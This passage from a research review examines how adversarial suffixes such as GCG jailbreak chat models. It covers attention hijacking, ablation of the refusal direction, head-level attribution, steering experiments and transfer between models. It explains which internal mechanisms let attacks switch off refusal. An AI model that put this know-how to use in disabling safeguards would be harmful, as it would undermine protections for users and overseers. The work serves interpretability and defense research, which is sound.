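The first feature is the more likely source of the unexplained variation between suffixes. A dominance score measures how much of the output comes from the suffix, but not how that contribution affects refusal. Two suffixes that both score 0.70 can therefore move the model in quite different directions. Ball and colleagues studied the residual stream rather than attention, so their results do not show how much of the movement away from refusal comes from hijacking. Hijacking strength alone predicts universality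 only moderately well, as we would expect if the most universal suffixes combine a high dominance score with a contribution that points away from refusal.

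## Tracing the takeover to the missing refusal

To find out how a suffix affects refusal, researchers measure what each part of the prompt contributes along the refusal direction. A suffix can weaken refusal by crowding out the harmful request's contribution, by counteracting it, or both. Current evidence suggests that both happen, though it comes from different models and attacks.

### The refusal direction

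Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction by comparing averages. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the final template tokens in every layer. For each position and layer, they then computed

*r* = (average of *x* over harmful instructions) − (average of *x* over harmless instructions).

Details that vary from one instruction to the next mostly average out, which leaves whatever separates harmful requests as a group from harmless ones.

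A model with 24 layers and five final template tokens has 120 such vectors. Arditi and colleagues chose one by testing the vectors' effects on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They wanted a vector that would stop the model from refusing harmful requests when removed, make it refuse harmless ones when added, and change little else.

Removing the direction means subtracting each residual stream vector's component along it. If *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one, then

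*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*.

With *r̂* = (1, 0), for example, the vector (4, 3) becomes (0, 3). Arditi and colleagues did this at every position in every layer. For the opposite test, they added *r* at every position, but only in the layer it came from.

They tested this on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed the models' scores on three common tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the loss of refusal did not come from general damage to the model.

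The direction is named for what it does, but it is less clear what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could be something like harm or danger. They also call their work an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

### One suffix on one small model

The same paper contains a short study of an adversarial suffix, and its account of "hijacked" attention heads predates the work of Ben-Tov and colleagues. Arditi and colleagues found one suffix that worked well on Qwen 1.8B Chat and chose 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses. They ran each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless instructions for comparison.

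They measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction at the last position before the answer. This similarity is the residual stream vector's component along the refusal direction, divided by the vector's length. It was high for harmful instructions and stayed high when a random suffix followed them, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. The random suffixes were just as long, so length alone cannot explain the fall.

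But the cosine can fall even when the refusal signal stays the same. Suppose the residual stream is (4, 3), with refusal along the first dimension. Its length is 5, so its cosine with the refusal direction is 4/5 = 0.8. If a suffix adds 9 to the second dimension, the vector becomes (4, 12) and the cosine drops to about 0.32, although the refusal component is still 4. This could still make refusal less likely, because each layer rescales the vector before using it, so the same refusal component becomes a smaller part of the layer's input.

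Arditi and colleagues projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads with the largest projections on harmful instructions. The adversarial suffix sharply reduced these projections compared with no suffix and with random suffixes. It also shifted the heads' attention to the suffix itself, whereas with a random suffix they attended mainly to the instruction.

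The heads may have written less toward refusal because they attended less to the instruction, but the suffix tokens could also have been writing against refusal. The choice of heads makes this second possibility easy to miss. The eight heads are those that write most toward refusal in ordinary prompts, so their contribution can drop the most. A head that normally writes nothing along the refusal direction, but writes strongly against it under attack, would not have been selected.

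Arditi and colleagues state that their analysis covers one model and one adversarial example, and is not a comprehensive account of the mechanism. The 128 instructions show that this suffix acts similarly on many requests, but provide no evidence about other suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues later studied many more suffixes but did not establish which directions they act on.

### Dilution and opposition

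A head's output along the refusal direction is again a sum over tokens:

refusal output = Σ (over *j* ≤ *i*) *aᵢⱼ* · *ρⱼ*, where *ρⱼ* = (*x*ⱼ *W*) · *r̂*.

The weight *aᵢⱼ* is the routing, as before, and *ρⱼ* is token *j*'s content along the refusal direction. For example, we treat the instruction and the suffix as one token each and give the instruction a content of +4.

| Case | Instruction's weight | Suffix's weight | Suffix's content | Refusal output |
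|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral suffix, no takeover | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Dilution | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Opposition | 0.50 | 0.50 | −4 | 0.0 |
| Takeover by a suffix that favors refusal | 0.05 | 0.95 | +4 | 4.0 |
| Takeover by a suffix that opposes refusal | 0.05 | 0.95 | −4 | −3.6 |

Dilution is the takeover by routing from the earlier toy examples, and opposition is the cancellation by content.

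The fourth case shows why hijacking alone is not enough for an attack. The suffix receives 95% of the attention, yet the head writes 4 units toward refusal, twice as much as with a neutral suffix. A second harmful request appended to the first might have this effect, because it could draw attention away from the original request while still giving the model good reason to refuse.

The last case goes beyond dilution. When the suffix's content is zero, taking more attention brings the output closer to zero but never below it. Suppose ten heads each write 2 units toward refusal, 20 in total, and a suffix takes over five of them. If it only dilutes, the total falls to 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 2 = 11, which may still be enough for a refusal. If it also opposes refusal, the total is 5 × (−3.6) + 5 × 2 = −8. A suffix that only dilutes must therefore take over nearly all the heads that matter, while one that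 also opposes refusal can succeed with far fewer.

Both mechanisms move the residual stream away from refusal, so the link that Ball and colleagues found between such a shift and a suffix's success is consistent with either. Telling them apart requires examining what the suffix tokens themselves contribute.

### Are suffix tokens empty sinks?

Research on attention sinks gives a reason to expect dilution. Ordinary sinks, such as the first token of a text, often pass on very little. One explanation, which *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also describes, is that they let an attention head do nothing. If suffix tokens were sinks of this kind, they would draw attention away from the instruction and pass on almost nothing.

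The same paper also points out that once attention concentrates on one position, the other tokens can do little to cancel that position's contribution. In the last case in the table, the instruction has a weight of only 0.05, so its content would have to be 76 instead of 4 to bring the output back to zero. The result in a head that the suffix has taken over therefore depends almost entirely on whether the suffix's content is neutral, favors refusal or opposes it.

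*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, connects suffix sinks with refusal. It finds that attack success rises and falls with the influence of these sinks. This fits both mechanisms, because a sink that receives more attention leaves less for the instruction, even if the sink is empty. Only an intervention that scales the sink's contribution after the softmax could rule out empty sinks, because an empty sink contributes zero and scaling it would have no effect.

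A more informative finding in that paper is that the sink tokens change the residual stream along the refusal direction. These changes accumulate across layers and suppress the stream's alignment with refusal. Each change can be small. For example, if the refusal component would otherwise be 4 and each of twelve layers subtracts 0.3, only 0.4 remains. The pattern appeared in several models and with several kinds of suffix attack, so the evidence for it is broader than the evidence from the study of Qwen 1.8B.

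The natural reading, that suffix sinks carry content that opposes refusal, holds if the change is what the sink tokens themselves write into the stream. It does not follow if the change is the difference between runs with and without the sink, because dilution also produces such a difference. In the toy head, an empty suffix that takes 95% of the attention writes nothing, yet it lowers the refusal output from 2 to 0.2, a change of −1.8 exactly along the refusal direction.

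Suffix sinks may also arise differently from ordinary ones. Ordinary sinks tend to form near the start of a text, as the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes, whereas a suffix comes near the end of the prompt. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink at the first position to three interacting parts of the model, including how the first MLP transforms information about position. Yet models that lack any one of these parts still form sinks, so different architectures can evidently produce the same attention pattern in different ways. An explanation of suffix sinks in one model may therefore not apply to another.

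Measuring the length of the residual stream vectors at the suffix tokens could help compare the two kinds of sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied models with between 410 million and 120 billion parameters and found that sinks appear when the vector at the first token becomes extremely long in the middle layers. If the vectors at the suffix tokens were also extremely long, the same mechanism would probably be producing both kinds of sink, and the suffix tokens would be more likely to have empty content. Vectors of normal length would suggest that the suffix attracts attention in some other way.

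### Heads that attacks push in opposite directions

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what attack tokens contribute. It compares three kinds of prompt on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion): harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside an attack that succeeded. Few attacks worked on these models, so about 10,000 attacked prompts yielded only 378 usable pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

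The refusal direction emerges in the middle layers of both models, at layer 14 in Llama 2 and layer 12 in Llama 3. To score heads in earlier layers, Yin and colleagues traced the direction backward through the heads' value and output matrices. This showed what kind of output from each head should later add to refusal. A head's score is how much of this output it produces at the end of the instruction, where the model has processed the whole prompt.

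They then kept the heads whose scores distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They measured the overlap between the two distributions of scores, which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common, and counted an overlap below 0.5 as a difference. They used the same threshold to test whether an attack changes a head's scores, and in which direction.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
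|---|---:|---:|
| Heads analyzed | 480 | 416 |
| Distinguish harmful requests and stay stable under attack | 43 | 80 |
| Distinguish harmful requests and score lower under attack | 20 | 21 |
| Distinguish harmful requests and score higher under attack | 19 | 17 |

Yin and colleagues call the lower-scoring heads "adversarially compromised" and the higher-scoring heads "safety-aligned". More than 60% of the compromised heads are in the first four layers, while the safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts barely changed for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

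To find which tokens cause these changes, they split each head's score into contributions from individual tokens. As in the formula for the toy head, a token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its content along the head's refusal-related direction, except that they subtract the head's average on harmless prompts from the content, then divide by the standard deviation on those prompts. Contributions from the attack text had a median of about −1.5 in the compromised heads and +1.5 in the safety-aligned heads. Contributions from the harmful request itself had medians within 0.15 of zero in both groups.

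The two totals have opposite signs partly because Yin and colleagues sorted the heads by whether attacks lower or raise their scores. Beyond that, the attribution shows that the attack text accounts for nearly all of the difference, and the request for almost none.

The score of −1.5 can reasonably be read as opposition to refusal, because zero on this scale is the average for harmless prompts. Attack text that drew all the attention but otherwise resembled harmless text would score about 0, so −1.5 means that the attack text writes less toward refusal than harmless text does. On the raw scale, it could still be neutral. If a head wrote +3 on average for harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 2, an attack text that took all the attention and wrote exactly 0 would score (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5.

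There are also signs of dilution. The compromised heads distinguish harmful from harmless requests when there is no attack, so the request's tokens presumably contribute something. Under attack they contribute almost nothing, most likely because they have lost most of their attention weight. A long attack text could cause that loss by its length alone.

The safety-aligned heads resemble the fourth case in the table, in which a suffix that favors refusal takes over. Attack text increases their output in favor of refusal, but the model still complies. Silencing these heads during attacks reduced the average activity of the middle layers by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. The heads are therefore one source of the signals that survive an attack. Yin and colleagues also used these signals to detect harmful prompts. But the activity measure ignores sign, so it does not show how much of the surviving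 activity favors refusal.

Yin and colleagues tested the role of the compromised heads by lowering their refusal output on harmful requests without any attack. Llama 3 then complied with 99.5% of requests it would normally refuse, and Llama 2 with 83.7%. The same change to equally many random heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%, which makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation. The random-head result for Llama 2 had a margin of error of 11.6 percentage points across ten runs, but even the top of that range is far below 83.7%.

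This experiment shows that opposition in a few early heads is enough to prevent refusal, but not that attacks depend on it. Yin and colleagues do not claim that they do. Their paired data include only successful attacks. If failed attacks lowered the same heads just as much, the lowering would not explain why some attacks work.

For adversarial suffixes, the larger problem is that the data mix GCG suffixes with other attacks, including prompts with many example dialogues and prompts written by another language model. These attacks may work differently. A long series of examples might mostly dilute the request while a GCG suffix opposes refusal, and in that case a median over both would describe neither. Even if four attack types had equal shares of the Llama 3 data, each would have only 44 pairs. It is also harder to separate the request from the attack text when a language model has rewritten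 the request, because the original wording may be gone.

The backward tracing is also weak because it follows attention heads but not MLPs. As written, the algorithm also drops the direct path by which the residual stream carries a vector unchanged from one layer to the next. The directions for the earliest heads, many steps from the middle layers, are therefore rough. They must still capture something real, since acting on them changes the models' behavior much more in the compromised heads than in random ones.

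The early position of these heads suggests how opposition and hijacking might be connected. In Gemma 2, the suffix dominated the attention output only after about layer 15 of 26. An attack could first write against refusal in early layers, changing the queries at the final template tokens, and those queries could then turn attention toward the suffix in later layers. This is speculative because it combines findings from different models and different mixes of attacks.

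### The missing experiment

Neither a takeover nor a surviving signal is decisive by itself, and other work on jailbreaks also suggests that parts of the prompt compete. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) found that the most important components of the network attended to the system prompt, the instruction and the suffix at the same time. If the instruction still reaches these components, something else must outweigh it. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that attacks with adversarial tokens placed before the request can succeed even while attention in most layers stays mainly on the request.

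Many causal studies, like the transplants by Ben-Tov and colleagues, move routing and content together. For instance, *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) inserts a head's whole activation from a successful jailbreak into a run where the model refuses. This shows which heads matter, but not whether they matter through routing or content.

Separating the two requires two more transplants between a pair of runs. In one run, a harmful instruction is followed by a suffix that succeeds. In the other, the same instruction is followed by a random suffix with the same number of tokens, and the model refuses. The first transplant gives the refused run the attention patterns of the successful run but keeps its contents. The second gives it the contents of the successful run but keeps its attention patterns. Adversarial suffixes suit this test unusually well because the instruction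 comes first and is the same in both runs. Its contents are therefore identical in every layer, and only the contents of the suffix and the template tokens need to be transplanted.

Applied to the toy head, with a successful suffix that both takes over attention and opposes refusal, the four combinations give these refusal outputs:

| | Contents from the refused run | Contents from the successful run |
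|---|---:|---:|
| Patterns from the refused run | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Patterns from the successful run | 0.2 | −3.6 |

Researchers would need all four. If the model complied only when the output fell below −1, neither transplant alone would make it comply, and someone who tried each separately might wrongly conclude that the head was irrelevant. The patterns alone lower the output by 1.8 and the contents alone by 2, but together they lower it by 5.6, because the suffix's content affects the output more when it gets more weight. In a network with many layers, the experimenter would also have to hold the chosen patterns or contents fixed in every layer, since changing either in one layer alters both in the next.

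No study appears to have done this for adversarial suffixes, but the method works, at least on small problems. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) used it on looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. In one task, the model follows links between letters. On the first prompt, it looks up C and finds that it leads to D. On the second, it looks up A, but the prompt also contains a link from C to E. Inserting the attention pattern from the first prompt into the second should make the model look up C in the second prompt and answer E. Inserting the whole output instead should carry over the answer D. The results confirmed that attention patterns can select what a model retrieves without changing the content.

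In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) ran the closest test on refusal. They steered models into complying with harmful requests by subtracting a refusal vector from the residual stream at every token. At each step of the answer, they first ran the model without steering and saved its attention weights. They then ran it with steering but forced it to use the saved weights, so steering could change the contents but not the routing. In a separate test, they froze the value vectors instead. The table gives attack success on 100 harmful requests.

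| Model | Steering alone | Attention weights frozen | Value vectors frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 80% | 74% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 83% | 70% | 33% |

Steering worked almost as well when the attention weights were frozen, so that it could not affect routing, and much less well when the value vectors were frozen. Steering the models to refuse harmless requests instead gave similar results. Across both tests, freezing the attention weights reduced steering's effect by an average of about 9 percentage points, and freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64.

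These numbers do not carry over to suffixes, because steering changes the contents directly and adds no tokens to the prompt that could compete for attention. Cheng and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 only from layer 15 onward, so the experiment left routing in earlier layers untouched. It does establish that a change in content can switch off refusal in Gemma 2 with almost no contribution from routing. Gemma 2 is also the model with the strongest evidence for attention hijacking, so opposition is a real possibility there. If a GCG attack on Gemma 2 still worked nearly as well with its attention patterns frozen to those of a random suffix, the takeover of attention would be mostly incidental. If the attack failed, the suffix would need the takeover, whatever its content does.

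## Checking other attacks, larger models and current systems

The evidence for attention hijacking comes mostly from GCG suffixes on small open models. Other jailbreaks also draw attention away from the harmful request, but it is less clear that their text dominates what the final template tokens receive. There is even less evidence about large models, reasoning models and commercial systems.

### Attention slipping

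*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) compared three kinds of attack on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral). The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN (an automated search that produces readable prompts) and many-shot jailbreaking, which precedes the request with example dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful questions.

Their measure, the attention rate, uses only attention weights. For each head, they added up the weights that the last position before the answer gives to the harmful request, then divided by the same sum for the request without any attack:

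attention rate = (weight on the request under attack) / (weight on the request alone).

A rate of 0.25 means that the request has lost three quarters of its attention in that head.

On Gemma 2, the median rate across all heads and layers was about 0.8 at the start of the GCG search and about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so length can explain the drop from 1 to 0.8 but not the further drop to 0.3. The rate also fell in the other three models.

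AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking don't produce a comparable series of weak and strong versions, so Hu and colleagues created one by replacing a random share of the text in finished attacks with a meaningless placeholder. The less they replaced, the more often the attack worked and the lower the attention rate was. They call the phenomenon universal, but three attacks are limited evidence for that. The placeholder is also a weak control, because any meaningful text might draw more attention than placeholders. Harmless dialogues of the same length would be a better comparison.

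A drop in attention is also not enough to make the model comply. The attention rate fell in both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but GCG succeeded on only 11% of requests on Llama 3.1, compared with 63% on Qwen 2.5. This fits the earlier finding that universal suffixes dominate even on instructions where they fail.

Unlike a suffix, text placed before the request can change the vectors at the request's positions. Many-shot jailbreaking puts all its text before the request, and AutoDAN puts text on both sides. These attacks might therefore change how the model represents the request, as well as how much attention the request gets.

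### How the two measures can disagree

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes contribute over 1.5 times as much as handwritten jailbreaks, as measured by the dominance score. Hu and colleagues used the attention rate, which tracks attention to the request, and found that it also falls under readable attacks. Both findings can be right, because an attack can draw attention away from the request even if its own text contributes less than a GCG suffix.

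Suppose the request gets 0.40 of a head's attention without any attack text. Two attacks each cut this to 0.12, with 0.60 going to the attack text and 0.28 to the template. All the content points in one direction, and the request and the template each have a content of 5.

| | GCG suffix | Readable jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention rate of the request | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Content of the attack text | 10 | 3 |
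| Output from the attack text | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Total output | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Dominance score of the attack text | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The request has slipped equally far in both cases, but the GCG suffix dominates about 1.6 times as strongly.

The median attention rate also counts every head equally. A head whose weight on the request falls from 0.01 to 0.003 has the same rate, 0.3, as one whose weight falls from 0.5 to 0.15. The dominance score adds up the heads' outputs first, so heads with small outputs have little influence on it.

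The attacks also differed. The handwritten jailbreaks in the study by Ben-Tov and colleagues were appended demands for cooperation, rather than long role-plays or dialogues. They still count as strong hijackers in that paper, though weaker than GCG suffixes. Readers therefore can't infer from lower attention to the request alone that the attack text took over, or from weaker dominance by that text that the request kept its attention.

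### Which tokens matter at which depth

Attention rates and dominance scores describe what happens during an attack but do not show which changes would stop it. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for the smallest such change. They paired each successful jailbreak with the plain request the model had refused. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors into directions that people can often interpret.

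Their method changes one token along one direction at a time. It estimates which change would bring the model's prediction for the first answer token closest to its prediction for the plain request. It then copies the value for that direction from the plain request, recalculates its estimates and repeats.

A handful of changes was usually enough to make the models refuse. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) needed six to eight on average and Gemma 3 (27 billion) needed about nine, though on Gemma 3 the changes worked reliably only from around layer 36 onward. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes.

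In the early layers of Llama 3.1, the method mostly selected tokens in the user's message. By layer 15, about halfway through the network, it tended to select the final template tokens, and nearly all the tokens it selected were punctuation or template tokens. Gemma 2 showed a similar shift. The study counts the jailbreak text among its "instruction tokens", so the changes in early layers do not show that the harmful request itself was decisive.

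The shift fits the path that Ben-Tov and colleagues found, but it would also fit a model without hijacking, because information about the prompt has to reach the last position in any case. The informative part is that most of this information has arrived by halfway through the network. Kumar and Ahuja did not measure attention or analyze the shift on Gemma 3, their largest model, so their results on it provide no direct evidence of hijacking.

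One of their examples looks like a mixture of lost refusal and competing content. An AutoDAN prompt had persuaded Llama 3.1 to help with acquiring firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. One, at a template token, strengthened a direction associated with harmful requests, and the other, at a punctuation mark in the message, weakened a direction associated with requests for computer code.

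These tests usually check just the first token of an answer, and count it as a refusal if it matches the first token of the original refusal. This can mislead, because a refusal and a harmful answer can both begin with "I", and the two began with the same word in 10% of the Llama pairs. Kumar and Ahuja also graded full answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and their method still did better than the earlier ones.

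*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* studied model components instead of tokens, searching Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) for a small set of connections that reproduces the model's compliance with GCG-style attacks. The most important components attend to the system prompt, the request and the suffix together. This doesn't contradict hijacking, since a component can attend to all three and still get most of its output from the suffix. The finding also comes from inspecting diagrams of the circuit, which do not measure each part's contribution.

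The circuit was tested by removing it while the model produced the first token, then letting the intact model continue. Refusals rose to between 36% and 80%, depending on the data and how the search was run. But starting with a random token already gave a refusal rate of 28 to 30%, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the opening of the response. Without the circuit, the model also produced almost the same output for every prompt, which suggests that the removal damaged more than the response to the attack.

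### Does a suffix exploit one model's quirks?

We could learn little about other models from hijacking in Gemma 2 if suffixes relied only on quirks of the model they were made for. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) argue in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* that jailbreaks transfer because models represent text in similar ways. They tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models, which range from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters according to an earlier version of the study, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025).

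To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the vector at the last template token, 80% of the way through each network. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest vectors. The similarity score is the overlap between the two models' lists of neighbors, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Among very similar models, an attack's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well, but among less similar models, how well it did so varied.

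They then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Training Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) to imitate Gemma 2 (27 billion) raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. GCG suffixes made on the imitating models after this training worked better on the imitated models than suffixes made before it.

This is good evidence that suffixes exploit something models can share, because the training included none of the imitated model's responses to harmful requests. But what they share may be a way of phrasing answers rather than a representation. The imitating model also learns the other model's phrasing, which could be enough for a suffix that suits that phrasing to transfer.

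Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transferred to other models far more often than jailbreaks written in a cipher, which seem to depend on quirks of particular models. GCG suffixes don't closely resemble either kind. Model families also split text into tokens differently, so the same suffix can become a different sequence of tokens in another model.

Angell and colleagues did not measure attention. A direct test would compare dominance scores on the new model between suffixes that transfer to it and suffixes that don't. If hijacking explains the transfer, the suffixes that transfer should have high dominance scores on the new model too.

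### Larger models, and searches that fail

The largest model Ben-Tov and colleagues studied has 8 billion parameters, and the largest in *Attention Slipping* has 9 billion. Yin and colleagues studied a model with 70 billion, but only in a preliminary analysis.

GCG often fails, which is an obstacle to these checks. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found it ineffective on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), although Ben-Tov and colleagues made working suffixes on both. The difference may come from the number of searches, their settings or the grader. A study of successful suffixes describes only what happens when the search works, which may be rare.

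Yeo and colleagues instead used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These reduced the activity of refusal-related directions at the final template tokens by 72% in Gemma 2 and 35% in Llama 3.1. In one Gemma 2 example, most of the drop came at a single word that marked the request as fictional. So a suffix can weaken refusal at the same positions through its meaning, perhaps without taking over attention as much as GCG suffixes do.

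GCG also seems to work less well on bigger models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that the success rate fell as model size grew, and that checking only for the absence of refusal phrases greatly overstated success. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) found almost no success on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model it tested, and so did not try the 27-billion-parameter version.

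The latter paper suggests that larger models may spread refusal over more directions. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that effective suffixes are harder to find for larger models. The paper generated only one suffix per configuration in its main runs, and one failed suffix is very little evidence that no effective suffix exists.

Suffixes made using other models can still work. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* compared 56 jailbreak techniques on eight recent open models and found ready-made GCG strings among the most effective. Across the 32 open models it tested, larger models were not consistently safer, and in most families they were more vulnerable. That trend combines many kinds of attack, so it does not contradict the finding that new suffixes are harder to find for larger models.

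### Reasoning models and deployed systems

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the final template tokens come just before the reasoning. When the model begins its answer, it can attend to everything it wrote while reasoning. A hijacked start might lead to harmful reasoning, but the model could also recognize the danger of the request as it reasons.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether reasoning makes models safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* ranks three reasoning models as the safest of its 32, but turning reasoning on made several Qwen 3 models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained models to reason about safety and then attacked them with GCG. Some produced reasoning disconnected from the final answer, though the answer could still be safe. The ranking of two of the training methods also changed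 depending on whether the attack was GCG or PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) measured attention in open reasoning models and found that long harmless reasoning draws attention away from a harmful request and weakens the refusal signal. This resembles dilution, but the distracting text is the model's own reasoning rather than a suffix.

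Commercial systems are harder to study because outsiders usually can't inspect the model's activations. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested several commercial models from late 2025, but its attack targeted the opening of the answer instead of using a suffix. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes returned an error from a separate safety mechanism, so its low attack success rate reflects the whole system, not just the model.

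None of the mechanism studies discussed here traced a suffix through a deployed system with separate classifiers. A classifier that receives only the finished answer never processes the suffix, so hijacking inside the main model cannot disable it. A classifier that also receives the prompt could itself be vulnerable, as the BERT-family classifiers were. Even if a classifier blocks an attack, the suffix may still have hijacked the main model.

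## Testing whether the model still registers the harm

When a jailbreak succeeds, the model may have failed to register that the request is harmful, or it may have registered the harm and complied anyway. Researchers try to tell which happened by looking for signs of harm in the model's internal state during a successful attack. The result depends heavily on where in the prompt they look, because in a model with causal attention, an adversarial suffix cannot affect the internal state at the tokens before it.

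### What the causal mask guarantees

A suffix comes after the instruction, so the causal mask prevents it from changing the vectors at the instruction's positions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, build a jailbreak detector on this argument. (They are a different group from the one behind *Attention Slipping*.)

A strong sign of harm at the last instruction token during a successful suffix attack shows only how the model represents the request by itself. It provides no information about the attack, because the reading would be the same whatever text the user appended.

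The suffix can change only what the model computes at tokens after the request. The suffix tokens may carry information about the request to the final template tokens, but that information might include the request's topic and not its harmfulness.

None of the studies below tests this relay directly. One could test it by blocking attention from the final template tokens to the instruction and checking whether the template tokens' vectors still differ between harmful and harmless requests. Any remaining difference must have come through the suffix.

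The guarantee does not extend to attacks that put text before the request or rewrite it.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) first gave three chat models harmful requests with and without the final template tokens. Without them, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3 (8 billion) and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen 2 (7 billion). The template tokens evidently contribute to refusal, but the models still refused most of the requests without them. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since chat training always includes these tokens.

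To find out what the model encodes at each position, Zhao and colleagues used its mistakes. They computed two average vectors in each layer, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then took harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused, and scored each by

*s* = cos(*h*, refused harmful average) − cos(*h*, answered harmless average).

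At the last instruction token, the mistakes were mostly closest to the average that matched their harmfulness. A harmful request that the model answered still looked like other harmful requests. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and the same request looked like the harmless ones that the model had answered. Of the positions tested near the end of the prompt, the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

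The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. The refusal direction comes from the same kind of subtraction at the last template token. On Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1.

Low similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions does not show that they mean different things. Ordinary steering also fails to show this, because adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction added.

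Zhao and colleagues separated them by asking after each request whether it could cause harm, and telling the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If the model registers more harm, it should be more likely to give the agreeable reply, "Certainly". The table gives the results for harmless requests.

| Direction added | Reply to the ordinary request | Reply to the question about harm |
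|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Can refuse | Shifts toward "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses | Mostly stays "No" |

Consistent with this, subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests tended to make the models reply "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote the wording of refusals, since here it promotes the opposite wording. The two directions are harder to compare with each other because Zhao and colleagues added them to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when they added it only to the instruction.

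The harmfulness direction also varies by type of harm. On Qwen 2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the matching refusal directions averaged 0.89. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for that category made the model reply "No" to every request in it, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so for only 32% of those requests. A weak reading can therefore mean that the researcher used the wrong harmfulness direction, rather than that the model missed the harm.

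### The result for GCG suffixes

Zhao and colleagues turned the score *s* into a classifier by averaging it over all layers and calling a prompt harmful if the average was positive. They applied the classifier to successful attacks. The table gives the share it still classed as harmful.

| Model | GCG suffixes | Persuasion | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
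| Llama 3 | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2 | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Jailbreak templates wrap the request in a longer text, such as a role-play. Persuasion attacks rewrite the request itself, for example as an educational exercise. In many cases, the sign of harm then disappears along with the refusal. With GCG suffixes, the sign of harm nearly always remains.

The meaning of the GCG column depends on which token counts as the end of the instruction, which the paper doesn't specify for prompts with a suffix. If it is the last token before the suffix, the causal mask prevents the suffix from affecting it, so the classifier will catch any request it would catch without the suffix. If it is the last token of the suffix, the result is a real finding, because it shows that a sign of harm still reached the end of the suffix, just before the template. The second reading is more likely, since the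 paper defines the position as the end of the user's instruction and its example places the suffix inside the user's message.

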